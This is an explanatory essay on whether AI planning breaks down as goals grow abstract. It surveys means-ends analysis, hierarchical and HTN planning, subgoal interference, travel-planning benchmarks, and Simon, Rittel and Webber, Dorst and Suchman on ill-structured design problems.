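# Does goal-directed planning stop working as goals become more abstract?

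## What does it mean to plan for an abstract goal?

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a course of action before taking it. An agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions) starts from a description of the current situation, works out what each available action would change, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. This works well for a goal like "book a refundable flight to Tokyo for under $900", which the agent can split into steps. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can plan in the same way for "be helpful" or "improve yourself". Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "abstract" for several different properties of a goal, and a method that handles one may fail on another.

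### States, actions and a goal test

A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to predict what each action would do. An action turns one state into another. A goal test checks whether an outcome meets the goal. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, the section *State Spaces* defines the goal as a function that returns true or false for any state. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one for which the function returns true, and search is the process of finding such a sequence.

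One of the textbook's examples is a video game on a grid. The player has to collect four coins and finish in a particular square, and each move uses a unit of fuel. The state consists of the player's position, the fuel left, and a true-or-false entry for each coin. Any state with the player in the right square and all four entries true meets the goal, however much fuel is left. Checking this takes no judgement, so a program can try thousands of routes in memory before it moves the player.

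*State Spaces* lists the assumptions behind this simple picture: the agent knows every possible state, always knows which one it is in, takes actions with fixed and known effects, and can tell whether a state satisfies the goal. Most of these assumptions fail even for ordinary errands. Air fares, for example, change between the search and the purchase. The textbook's later chapters relax the assumptions, with methods for handling hidden facts and uncertain effects. They also allow preferences to be expressed as rewards and punishments instead of a set of goal states, but somebody still has to supply the rewards. Uncertainty about the world has a large technical literature, but "be helpful" seems like a different kind of problem because it is uncertain what would count as success.

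### The General Problem Solver

The classic example of planning by splitting up a goal is the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program from the late 1950s. Its main method, means-ends analysis, is to find a difference between the present state and the goal, then choose an action that reduces it. Any obstacle to that action becomes a smaller goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) introduced the method in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* with the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to ask for one.

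GPS does this with three types of goal that trigger one another. To transform one object into another, the program compares them, picks the most important difference, and sets up the goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it looks in a table for an operator (an action) that affects that kind of difference, and sets up the goal of applying it. To apply an operator, it checks whether the object has the right form. If not, it sets up the goal of transforming the object into that form, and the process repeats on this smaller problem.

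Newell, Shaw and Simon traced the procedure on a problem in logic. The program starts with the formula "R and (not-P implies Q)" and must reach "(Q or P) and R". GPS compares the two and finds R on the wrong side, so it applies a rule that swaps the sides. Next it finds that the bracket contains "implies" where the target has "or". The first rule in the table that affects this difference requires the bracket to contain an "or" already, which is the same difficulty again, so GPS rejects it. The second rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q". Another swap gives "Q or P", the formula matches the target, and GPS stops, having set up sixteen goals.

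All of this depends on having the target written out in full. The program can detect that R is in the wrong place only by comparing the current formula with a target formula in which R is in the right place. Without a target formula, it can't make the first comparison, so it has no difference to look up in the table of operators.

Newell, Shaw and Simon used the name "principle of subgoal reduction" for the general idea of replacing a goal with a set of easier ones. They presented it as a rule of thumb and pointed out that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it. The suspicion that a program might play well without breaking its goal into subgoals is therefore about as old as the technique.

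### Subgoals, policies and scaffolds

A subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues because reaching it helps with another goal, as getting the new battery helps with the trip to school. Decomposition means splitting a goal into subgoals, pursuing them separately and combining the results. An explicit plan is a list or tree of steps that the agent or its designer writes down for the agent to follow.

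An agent can also act without a plan, by following a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and it need not represent where the actions lead. A driver follows a policy when braking at red lights and a plan when driving a route written out in advance. Programs usually learn policies through reinforcement learning, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

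Most of the recent argument concerns language-model agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers make it an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, a program that supplies tools (such as a web browser or a payment system), keeps a memory, and runs the model repeatedly. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI scaffolding* describes the central device as a loop in which the model receives its earlier actions and observations and generates the prompt for its next step, so no person has to prompt it each time. A scaffold may require the model to write an explicit plan first or let it choose one action at a time.

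### Coarse, distant and broad

"Abstract" can mean that a description leaves out detail. GPS used this kind of abstraction in its second method, called planning. The program takes a logic problem, drops the connectives, the negations and the order of the symbols, and solves what is left. For example, "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" becomes "(PR)(QR)". The program then uses the solution to the simplified problem as an outline for solving the full one, though the outline may not work. In Newell, Shaw and Simon's example, the first plan could not be carried out once the details were restored, but the second could. The simplified problem's goal test, whether the program had reached "(PQ)", was still as exact as the original's.

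It can also mean that the task has a long horizon, with the outcome many steps away. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. LibreTexts' *Means–Ends Analysis* gives the standard decomposition: move all but the largest disc out of the way, move the largest, then move the rest on top of it, treating each smaller stack the same way. With 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, but anyone can see at a glance whether the puzzle is solved.

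The sense of "abstract" that causes trouble is "broad". A broad goal has no agreed goal test and often no finishing point. It can still be only one step away. "Write one sentence to comfort a friend" takes a single step, but two sensible people may disagree about whether the sentence succeeded. Adding detail doesn't make a goal less broad either. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had language models write travel itineraries down to the minute, and that detail didn't settle whether the holiday would be any good.

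A goal can meet one half of that definition without meeting the other. Programmers of software agents distinguish achievement goals, which an agent meets by reaching a state, from maintenance goals, which it meets by maintaining one. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses the difference in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. An achievement goal requires that a condition hold eventually, and a maintenance goal requires that it always hold. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a maintenance goal that never finishes but can be tested with a thermometer, whereas a wedding speech is over within ten minutes but has no comparable test of success.

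A goal can also be difficult without being vague. The textbook section *Problem Solving as Search* gives the example of breaking a well-made cipher. The set of possible keys is clear and the test for the right one is exact, but with a long enough key the search is hopeless.

### From a flight to Tokyo to "improve yourself"

Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Tokyo for under $900, leaving on any day in the second week of May. The goal test requires a confirmed ticket in the traveller's name, to either Tokyo airport, leaving that week, at a total price below $900, under fare rules that return the money on cancellation.

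Means-ends analysis handles this much as it handled the logic problem. The difference between the current state and the goal is that no ticket exists, and paying for a fare removes that difference. Paying requires a passport name, a card and a chosen fare, so each of these becomes a subgoal. The traveller supplies the first two, and the agent searches for a fare and finds a Friday flight at $780. This passes every part of the test except that the fare is not refundable. The flexible fare on the same flight is refundable but costs $1,040, which creates a new difference in price. GPS would accept this exchange if the price difference were easier to remove, and here it is, because on Tuesday the flexible fare is $870. The agent pays, checks the confirmation against every part of the test, and stops. Even this case needs a little specification (working out what would count as meeting the goal),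 because "refundable" might include a refund in vouchers. The agent can settle this by asking the traveller one question.

Now give the agent "plan a good holiday". The procedure stalls at the first comparison, because nobody has said how a good holiday differs from a bad one in terms that a program could check. One way out is to narrow the goal. *TREK* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, scores itineraries by fixed rules with no language model as judge, and for its tasks there is a reference answer, verified by people, that demonstrably earns the maximum. Planning can start again on those terms, though the goal has become "satisfy these constraints". The gap between the two goals is real. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models and found that they favoured itineraries that were technically feasible but exhausting, and far from what the travellers' profiles asked for. (The fatigue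 in that experiment came from a simulator built on a language model, so it is an estimate of how people would feel and not a record of it.)

Another option is to build a test from human judgement. *TripScore* (2025) first rejects infeasible plans, then scores the rest on quality, using weights that its developers fitted to travel experts' choices between pairs of plans. They used the score to train a fairly small open model. Before this training, experts preferred a closed commercial model's plans to the small model's in 70% of comparisons. Afterwards they did so in 48%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and the small model was deployed in a travel-planning application. This is good evidence that people can build a usable test for a goal that doesn't come with one. But the test measures what travel experts prefer on the whole, so it may be of little use to a particular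 traveller who hates museums.

The goal "be helpful to this traveller" does not specify what kind of output the agent should produce. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) draws on real users' queries. Some require the agent to elicit preferences that the user has not stated. Others cannot be solved with the agent's tools, and the right response is to recognise this. Helping might therefore mean booking something, asking a question or declining, and the agent learns which only as the conversation goes on. The goal also has no natural end, since a traveller who has booked a flight may then need a hotel, and later help with a delayed connection.

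With "improve yourself", the agent also has no traveller, who would have been the obvious person to ask. It could become faster, more accurate or cheaper to run, and a change that helps with one may hurt another. The agent could compare changes by their benchmark scores, but a benchmark score is a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for the goal and can rise when what people cared about has not improved. The instruction still applies after every gain, so the agent never finishes. A change may also alter the system that judges whether it helped.

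### Three versions of the claim

People who say that planning stops working for abstract goals may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that planning for broad goals takes too much computation. Newell, Shaw and Simon observed that the exploration needed to solve a problem generally grows exponentially with the number of steps in the solution, and a goal like "improve yourself" seems to allow endless steps of every kind. If computation is the only problem, then better decomposition or more computing power should help, and breadth matters only because broad goals tend to require large searches.

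A stronger claim is that planning for an abstract goal is impossible, because there is no test for whether a plan achieves it. Newell and Simon (1976) held that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. In chess, their example, the test for checkmate is simple, but players lack a generator of winning moves. By that definition, "be helpful" does not yet state a problem. The obvious reply is that an agent can work out a test as it goes. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, describes an architect who does this, starting on a house with no definite criterion for a good one. Anyone who defends the impossibility claim has to explain why that would not count as planning, or why the resulting test would not be faithful to the goal.

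In the last version, planning for broad goals is possible, but it isn't what guides capable systems. LessWrong's reference entry on goal-directedness describes agents that don't represent a goal internally but follow policies that bring their surroundings to a particular state. A language-model agent might work this way for its broad goals and plan for its narrower ones. It could write out a list of steps for the Tokyo booking, while its habit of asking whether vouchers count came from training and wasn't on any list.

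A failed trip plan can be relevant to any of these claims, depending on how it failed. *TREK* reports that every model scored below 5% on ten-city trips in Natural Plan, a 2024 benchmark that marks answers by exact match. Those goals had a perfect test, so the failures support the claim about cost, if they support any claim here. The exhausting holidays in *Trip+* are better evidence that something goes wrong when a goal has no test.

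## When does splitting a goal into subgoals make planning easier?

If planning for broad goals fails only because it takes too much computation, the obvious remedy is to plan in coarse terms first and fill in the detail later. This is best checked on goals with an exact test for success, where vagueness can't explain a failure. Coarse description doesn't by itself make planning fail, and it can greatly reduce the computation needed, but only under conditions that many practical problems don't meet.

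### Where the saving comes from

Suppose an agent can choose among b actions at each step, and the shortest plan has d steps. If the agent can't tell which actions are promising, it may have to try all b^d sequences of that length. With three actions and twelve steps, that is 3^12, or 531,441 sequences.

Now suppose the agent knows two situations that its plan will pass through, one after four steps and one after eight. It can search for a route to the first, then from the first to the second, and then from the second to the goal. Each search covers at most 3^4 = 81 sequences, for a total of at most 243. In general, splitting a plan into k equal parts leaves about k·b^(d/k) sequences to search, because separate searches add to the total, whereas each extra step within a search multiplies the number of sequences. Richard Korf analysed this saving in 1987, and Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building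 and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, extend the derivation to parts of unequal size. The saving is greatest when the parts are about equal. Splitting the same twelve steps into ten, one and one still leaves up to 59,055 sequences to search.

The agent also has to find the intermediate situations, which it does by solving a coarse version of the problem. If the coarse version has three steps with three choices at each, solving it adds 27 sequences to the search, for a total of 270.

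Adding more levels of detail reduces the search further. Suppose that each abstract step expands into three steps at the next level down, and that each expansion means searching 27 sequences. A plan with 27 concrete steps then needs 13 expansions (one at the top, three below it and nine below those), or 351 sequences. Blind search would involve more than 7.6 trillion. A plan three times as long needs 40 expansions and 1,080 sequences, so the number of sequences grows roughly in proportion to plan length. *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving* (Knoblock, 1991) identified a set of assumptions that guarantee this drop from exponential to linear growth, and *Empirical results* (Knoblock, 1993) demonstrated it on the Tower of Hanoi.

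The coarse description also has to be the right kind. Planners usually make one by deleting facts from the problem, as the General Problem Solver did when it dropped the connectives from its logic formulas. Bergmann and Wilke give a simple case where this fails. A program has to raise a counter from 0 to 8, one unit at a time, while many other actions are also available. The counter's value is a single fact, so deleting it leaves no problem to solve, and keeping it leaves the problem as hard as before. Grouping the values into low (0 to 3), medium (4 to 7) and high (8 to 11) does help. The abstract plan then goes from low to medium to high, and the program makes two four-step searches instead of one eight-step search. Deleting facts can't produce a concept like "medium", and in Bergmann and Wilke's system a person has to supply the abstract vocabulary and the rules that connect it to the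 concrete one.

### Abstract plans that can't be filled in

The arithmetic above assumes the agent never commits to an intermediate situation that turns out to be a dead end. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call this condition the downward refinement property. A hierarchy of descriptions has this property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the agent can fill in every abstract plan without switching to a different one.

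A Tower of Hanoi with two discs can be split into one subgoal for each disc. Both discs start on the left peg, with the small one on top, and both must end on the right peg. The agent plans the moves for one disc while ignoring the other, then adds the other disc's moves without changing the ones it has already chosen.

If the agent plans for the big disc first, the abstract plan is a single move from left to right. The agent first moves the small disc to the middle peg to make room, then moves it to the right peg after the big disc has moved. These three moves solve the puzzle. A roundabout plan for the big disc, from left to middle to right, would also work, because the agent can always move the small disc out of the way. Planning the big disc first therefore has the property.

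If the agent plans for the small disc first, the obvious abstract plan is again a single move from left to right. But the big disc can't move before the small disc does, because the small disc is on top of it, and it can't move to the right peg afterwards, because the small disc is already there. The agent has to return to the abstract level and find the longer plan of moving the small disc to the middle and then to the right. The puzzle and its goal test are the same in both cases, which differ only in which disc the abstract plan ignores.

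Helmert (2011) writes in *The Fast Downward Planning System* that real planning problems rarely come with a guarantee of the downward refinement property, which holds when every abstract plan can be completed. Bacchus and Yang therefore asked what happens when an abstract plan has only some probability of being completed. Suppose each plan has ten possible versions at the next level of detail, and half of all versions can be extended further. A wrong choice then leads on average to five promising continuations, each of those leads to five more, and the agent may follow them almost to the most detailed level before they all fail. Each added level multiplies the work by about five. With four levels, the agent does on the order of 125 times as much work as it would if every abstract plan could be completed.

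A fifty-fifty chance can therefore cancel the saving, but on long problems, 125 times a small number may still be far less work than blind search. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, found that abstraction speeds up search considerably when the chance of filling in a plan is very high or very low, but not necessarily when it is in between. Very low chances allow fast search because wrong choices fail almost at once. In the example with ten versions, this happens when fewer than one version in ten can be extended. But abstract plans usually have many possible versions, so this favourable range is narrow, and poor hierarchies mostly fall in the unfavourable middle range.

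Bacchus and Yang also found that planning is typically easier when failures come early. A hierarchy in which plans become more likely to succeed as they become more detailed usually works better than one with the same chances in the opposite order, because the agent wastes less work on plans that fail at the last moment. For example, a traveller who checks whether a visa is possible before comparing hotels avoids researching hotels for a trip they can't take.

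A designer can sometimes guarantee that abstract plans will work in detail. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, define a "sound abstraction" as one in which every plan that provably works at the abstract level has a detailed version that also provably works. Their example is a shipment travelling from a warehouse to a café. The detailed description includes individual roads, some of which the driver can't use in bad weather or with an express shipment. The coarse description includes only major routes and leaves out the weather and the type of shipment, but it labels some shipments "priority" and bars them from one route. That label keeps the information needed to rule out plans that would fail in detail. Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions for checking whether an abstraction is sound, but someone still has to write both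 descriptions and the mapping between them.

### Subgoals that undo one another

Dividing a problem also saves little if solving one part undoes another. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which splits naturally into the subgoals "A on B" and "B on C".

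Suppose the agent starts with the subgoal "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off B, which undoes the subgoal it just achieved. It finishes in five moves.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The agent can put B on C in one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To put A on B, the agent has to take the stack apart, which undoes "B on C". Working on one subgoal at a time, it needs seven moves in total.

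The best plan moves C to the table, B onto C, and then A onto B. The first move is a step towards "A on B", the second achieves "B on C", and the third achieves "A on B". An agent that must finish one subgoal before starting the other can't produce this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with. Neither a vague goal nor a long horizon explains the difficulty, since the goal test is perfect and the plan has only three moves.

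In the block problem, the agent can avoid undoing completed subgoals by interleaving its work on them. But all known methods for solving the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube disturb pieces that are already in place and restore them later. An agent can store useful sequences of moves as single units, called macro-operators, so that it doesn't have to plan these temporary disruptions from scratch each time. Korf showed in 1985 that well-chosen macro-operators can turn an exponential search into a polynomial one in some domains.

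On many standard test problems, however, splitting up a joint goal works well. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner measured difficulty by a number they call width, and showed that many benchmark domains are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. Most benchmark goals ask for several facts at once, so they used the same simple search both to order these facts and to achieve them one at a time. Goals therefore interfere with each other only in particular combinations.

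We can often predict whether splitting a goal will make planning easier from how the parts of the problem depend on each other. Helmert describes a postal service that has to send a parcel from one city to another. Cars serve the streets within each city, and a truck serves the highway between them. A sensible planner first decides that a car will take the parcel to the highway, the truck will carry it across, and another car will deliver it. It can safely leave the driving routes until later because the parcel depends on the vehicles, but the vehicles don't depend on anything else. If the truck ran on fuel that had to arrive as a parcel, the dependence would be circular, and the subproblem of moving the truck might be as hard as the original delivery.

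Helmert notes that planning is still PSPACE-complete for tasks without circular dependence. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Helmert's planner, Fast Downward, therefore uses decomposition only to guide an ordinary search over individual actions. It ignores some of the dependencies and uses the simplified problem to estimate how far each state is from the goal. In 2004 it won the classical, non-optimising track of the International Planning Competition, which suggests that an imperfect decomposition can usefully guide a search even when it would not produce a working plan by itself.

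### Large speed-ups and much longer plans

*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1993) describes ALPINE, a program that automatically creates coarse descriptions of a problem and passes them to a planner called PRODIGY. ALPINE sorts the problem's facts into levels so that filling in a lower level never changes a fact the planner has settled at a higher level. This doesn't ensure that every abstract plan can be completed.

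In one test, a robot had to arrange boxes in a set of rooms with locked doors and scattered keys. ALPINE put the boxes' rooms at the top level, followed by the keys, the locks and the robot's own location. Details such as opening doors and walking up to things were at the bottom. With this hierarchy, PRODIGY examined 194 nodes (points in its search) instead of 4,069, and its plan had 45 steps instead of 76. In a machine-shop problem that involved making and finishing two parts, the number of nodes fell from 5,150 to 39.

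These were favourable examples. Across the solvable problems in each set of 250 random problems, Knoblock found no statistically significant advantage in time, because on easy problems ALPINE took longer to build a hierarchy than the hierarchy saved. On harder problems, such as robot tasks with plans of 40 steps or more, the advantage was clear, and about as large as that from handwritten search rules.

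Knoblock also tried hierarchies from an older program, ABSTRIPS, which uses the same hierarchy for every problem in a domain. One problem required the robot to put two boxes in their rooms and leave two doors closed. At the abstract level, the ABSTRIPS hierarchy ignored whether a door was open when the robot moved, so in the abstract plan the robot closed a door and then went through it. PRODIGY took 83 seconds with this hierarchy, 14.5 seconds with none and 10.2 seconds with ALPINE's. Knoblock acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because the ABSTRIPS hierarchies were designed for a planner that searches differently. Still, the example shows why the details a planner can ignore at first depend on the goal. It can ignore doors if the robot only has to move boxes, but not if the robot also has to leave a door closed.

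Bäckström and Jonsson showed in 1995 that ALPINE, Knoblock's method, can also produce plans exponentially longer than the shortest possible one, a result they recall in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*. This is consistent with the experiments, where ALPINE's plans were shorter than the ones PRODIGY found alone. PRODIGY alone often took a roundabout route, whereas Bäckström and Jonsson compared the method with the best plan that exists. A coarse description leaves out how many concrete steps each abstract step will need, so a short abstract plan may expand into a very long concrete one. The long plan still reaches the goal, so an agent that checks only for success won't notice the extra length.

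### Decompositions written in advance

A person can also write the decomposition beforehand. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner starts with a task and a library of methods, each of which breaks one kind of task into smaller tasks. It applies methods until only actions it can carry out directly remain.

Michael Staud gives an example in the hierarchical-planning workshop papers from the 2025 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). The task is to build a toy city with two quarters, each with room for two buildings. One method breaks the city into its two quarters. Others make a quarter residential, with two houses, or industrial, with one power plant, and the finished city needs a quarter of each type. Suppose houses can be built only once the city has power. If the planner makes the first quarter residential, it gets stuck at the first house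 and has to go back and build the power plant first. The methods let the planner skip most arrangements of buildings, but it can still make choices that fail at a lower level of the plan.

Methods for splitting tasks into subtasks don't make planning easy in the worst case. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that if methods can call themselves and the planner can interleave the steps of different tasks, no algorithm can decide for every problem whether a plan exists. Their proof treats methods as the rules of a grammar and actions as letters. It sets up two tasks whose actions must alternate so that both spell the same string. A plan then exists only if the two grammars have a string in common, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars of this kind.

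If every method for splitting a task lists its subtasks in a fixed order, and the problem is described by a finite list of true-or-false facts, an algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists, though the time it needs still grows exponentially in the worst case. If methods also can't call themselves, even indirectly, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as ordinary planning without methods. These results cover every possible library of methods, including badly designed ones. Someone who writes methods for a warehouse will avoid most of the bad cases, which is why hierarchical task networks (HTNs) can work well in practice.

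The efficiency therefore comes largely from the person who writes the methods. David Chan, Mark Roberts and Dana Nau, also in the ICAPS papers, list the need for a complete set of expert-written methods among the main limitations of HTNs. They propose a planner that breaks goals into subgoals where it has a method and uses ordinary search where it doesn't. In preliminary tests on one hand-built domain, adding methods consistently improved on search without them, even when the set was incomplete. Partial knowledge is easier to get, but somebody still has to know how goals of that kind usually break down. People know this about deliveries and machine shops, but it is much less clear who could write the methods for "improve yourself".

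### How people handle several subgoals

People also break up problems without being given a list of methods, and they don't always work on one subgoal at a time. Correa, Callaway and colleagues, in *Compositional subgoal representations*, point out that focusing on a single subgoal gives a person less to consider, but can make them miss an action that would help with several. Someone who plans a trip to the bank and then a trip to the post office may not notice that the two are on the same street.

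Correa and colleagues built a formal model of a planner that can pursue several subgoals together. It explained people's behaviour better than a model that takes subgoals one by one, and better than models that look a limited number of steps ahead without using subgoals. Someone who plans this way could solve Sussman's block problem in three moves, because considering both subgoals together makes it obvious why B should go on C before they pick up A. People could pursue only a limited number of subgoals at once, and the limit varied from person to person.

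## Can you plan for a goal that has no test of success?

A planner that moves parcels or blocks can check whether it has succeeded. An architect who agrees to design a house has no such test at the start, and neither does a city government that sets out to reduce poverty. Yet architects finish houses and cities draw up plans, so either they are doing something other than planning, or planning can start without a goal test. Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver (GPS), thought it could, and designers and philosophers have since disputed how much of this work his account explains.

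### Six marks of a well-structured problem

Simon called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six properties. He thought a formal definition was impossible, partly because the properties depend on how powerful the problem solver is. In plain terms, they are:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A description, which Simon called a problem space, covers the starting state, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider.
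3. The description also covers every move the solver might consider, including moves that the rules forbid.
4. Anything the solver could learn about the problem fits into one or more such descriptions.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the description predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Proving a theorem in formal logic has a definite test of success, because a program can check any proof line by line, but the problem can still fail the requirement about knowledge. A person looking for a proof may fill in a truth table, borrow an idea from a similar proof, or reason about the logical system from outside it. None of these is a move within the system's rules, and if the solver uses a resource that nobody listed beforehand, the problem is ill structured by this standard. People said that the theorem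 provers of the time lacked ingenuity, and Simon commented that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally means leaving the original problem space.

Chess has an exact test for checkmate and, in principle, a best move in every position. But no player could compute that move, so a chess program maximised an approximate score. The highest-scoring move might still lose. The opponent's reply produced a position the program might not have expected, and it had to work out its problem again. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move and ill structured over a whole game.

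He also suggested that all problems start out ill structured and become well structured when somebody prepares them for a solver. The two kinds may differ only in how much knowledge might turn out to be relevant. If so, the methods that work on puzzles should also work for designing a house.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Chess players can't check every move against the definition of winning, but the rules do define it, so a program with unlimited computing power could find the best move in any position. No amount of computing power would settle whether a particular family should have a bigger kitchen or a bigger garden, because the architect and the client don't yet have a test for which is better.

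### How an architect proceeds

Simon's description of the architect at work is more persuasive. The client arrives with a budget and a few needs, such as a number of rooms, and from these the architect derives figures such as the floor area. Designing a house also reminds the architect of matters that any design has to settle early, including the plot, the style, the number of storeys and the type of frame. The client may not have mentioned any of these, and they come from the architect's memory and reference books.

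Each item then brings up others. A house needs a floor plan and a structure. The structure needs supports, a roof, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities include plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect gets to the heating, more exact requirements come to mind, such as keeping the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Say the walls and roof cover 4,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU an hour for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. The house then loses 0.1 × 4,000 × 75 = 30,000 BTU an hour. The architect, who started without a test for a good house, can now test a heating system by checking whether it can replace that much heat.

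At any moment, then, the architect may be working on a problem that GPS could handle. But the whole house never has a fixed problem space, because new materials, ideas and objections can turn up at any stage. A scale model may reveal relations between parts that the architect couldn't see in the drawings.

Simon proposed a system with two parts that take turns. A problem solver like GPS works on the current small problem. A recognition process then picks out familiar features of the design so far and retrieves the goals, requirements and options that go with them. This changes the problem, and the solver continues with the new version. A robot could work the same way, except that many of the changes would come from its surroundings, such as when an action has an effect the robot didn't predict.

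Simon argued that a solver that can handle only a few items at a time would still have to search, even if it gathered all the relevant knowledge first and then solved a fixed problem. It couldn't use all that knowledge at once, so it would have to find the right items at the right moment.

Simon admitted that this way of working leads to mistakes. An architect concentrating on one part can easily neglect its connections with the others. A late decision may undo an early one after the architect has forgotten the reasons for the early one, and some requirements never come to mind. As a result, the finished design may satisfy every requirement the architect thinks of at the final check and still violate others that an earlier draft met.

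A planner that stacks blocks can also undo its own work, but it finds the damage as soon as it compares the blocks with the goal. The architect checks the final design using the same memory that produced it, so passing the check is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

Training reduces the danger. Architects learn to divide a house into parts that affect one another as little as possible, and to decide general matters such as style early enough to guide the rest. (The order also affects the result. An architect who starts with the façade will produce a different kind of house from one who starts with the rooms.)

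An organisation can also divide the remembering among many people. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed, range and armour in general terms, and naval constructors drew the approximate shape. The departments for engines, guns, torpedoes and signalling then joined in turn. When their requirements clashed, they met to find the compromises that would harm the ship least. About fourteen departments helped to settle the final details.

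The architect and the navy both make tests as they go, which partly answers the claim that planning requires a goal test. It is harder to establish whether those tests are faithful to the original goal, although the Sea Lords at least agreed on what a battleship was for.

### Problems with no right answer

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, wrote about problems without such agreement. They called the problems that science had developed to deal with "tame" and the problems of social policy "wicked". Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. If one official attributes poverty to low wages and another to a lack of skills, their descriptions already point to different remedies.

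Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A chess player stops at checkmate, but planners working on poverty stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They can't experiment freely either, because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. Rittel and Webber concluded that policies can't meaningfully be correct or false, and that it makes little sense to call one optimal without heavy qualification.

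Even when a goal has no test of success, some plans can be better than others, and a planner can make a lot of progress step by step just by comparing them. An architect can prefer one floor plan to another without being able to define a good house. Travel experts made similar judgments for *TripScore* when they chose between pairs of itineraries. But comparisons don't determine when a plan is good enough.

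Simon's view is therefore more compatible with Rittel and Webber's than it looks. Simon held that familiar methods can handle an ill-structured problem one piece at a time. That could be true of a housing policy even if, as Rittel and Webber held, nobody can certify the overall result as correct.

Dorst (2006) objects in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* that Simon assumed what he needed to show. In Simon's account, the architect's problem "soon converts itself" into a well-structured one through recall from memory. Dorst thinks this conversion is a major part of the work, but Simon explains it only by an unspecified "noticing and evoking mechanism". Two architects with different memories will interpret the brief differently, and each later interpretation builds on the earlier ones, so they are probably never solving the same problem. Dorst also points out that a blurred boundary between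 two kinds of problem doesn't make them the same kind.

Simon rejected the idea that all the real work lies in setting up a problem. If it did, he argued, people who tackled several puzzles of one type would find only the first one difficult. This argument is convincing for puzzles but less so for designing houses, because each new client has a different family and plot, and the architect has to set up the problem again.

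Dorst's alternative comes partly from a study with Nigel Cross of how designers work. The designers developed the problem and the solution together, rather than fixing the problem first, and both remained unstable until an idea turned up that connected them. Dorst also borrows an example from Armand Hatchuel, in which a group of friends meet on a Saturday night. If they want to see a good film, they have a problem to solve. A party is something they have to design, so they must imagine what kind of party it could be, find out what would work, and develop a way of deciding together. The friends have no agreed test for a good film either, but they can choose from the cinema listings, whereas for a party they have to come up with the options as well as a way to choose between them.

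In *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, Goel (1992) looked for evidence of the boundary that Simon denied. Goel recorded professional designers thinking aloud for two to three hours and reported on three of them. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a machine for it, and an instructional designer wrote a teaching package. Goel compared them with two students whom Newell and Simon had recorded solving a puzzle in which they had to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT.

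Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions and 1.3% in the design sessions. The designers decided for themselves when to stop, based on their own preferences, professional standards and the client's expectations. They also tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do, whereas changing a puzzle in this way would mean no longer solving it. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them, or 7.4%, while one of the puzzle solvers made 6 of 30, or 20%. A designer can cope with so many parts because most of the connections can be ignored, but wrongly ignoring one can cause the mistakes that Simon described.

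Five people are too few to support general percentages, and the designers were experts while the puzzle solvers were undergraduates. Goel also found the two kinds of work hard to tell apart at the level of individual states and moves. This partly supports Simon, who argued that ill-structured problems don't need new kinds of basic process. The differences appeared at a higher level, in how people organised their work and who decided it was finished.

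### Plans as aids to action

Other critics doubted that plans control action. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use plans as a resource when they act, but that plans don't determine their actions in detail. In her example, a canoeist about to go down some rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two large rocks and then work across to the right. Once in the rapids, the canoeist relies on skill and responds to the current. The plan is still useful because it helps the canoeist get into a good position to use that skill.

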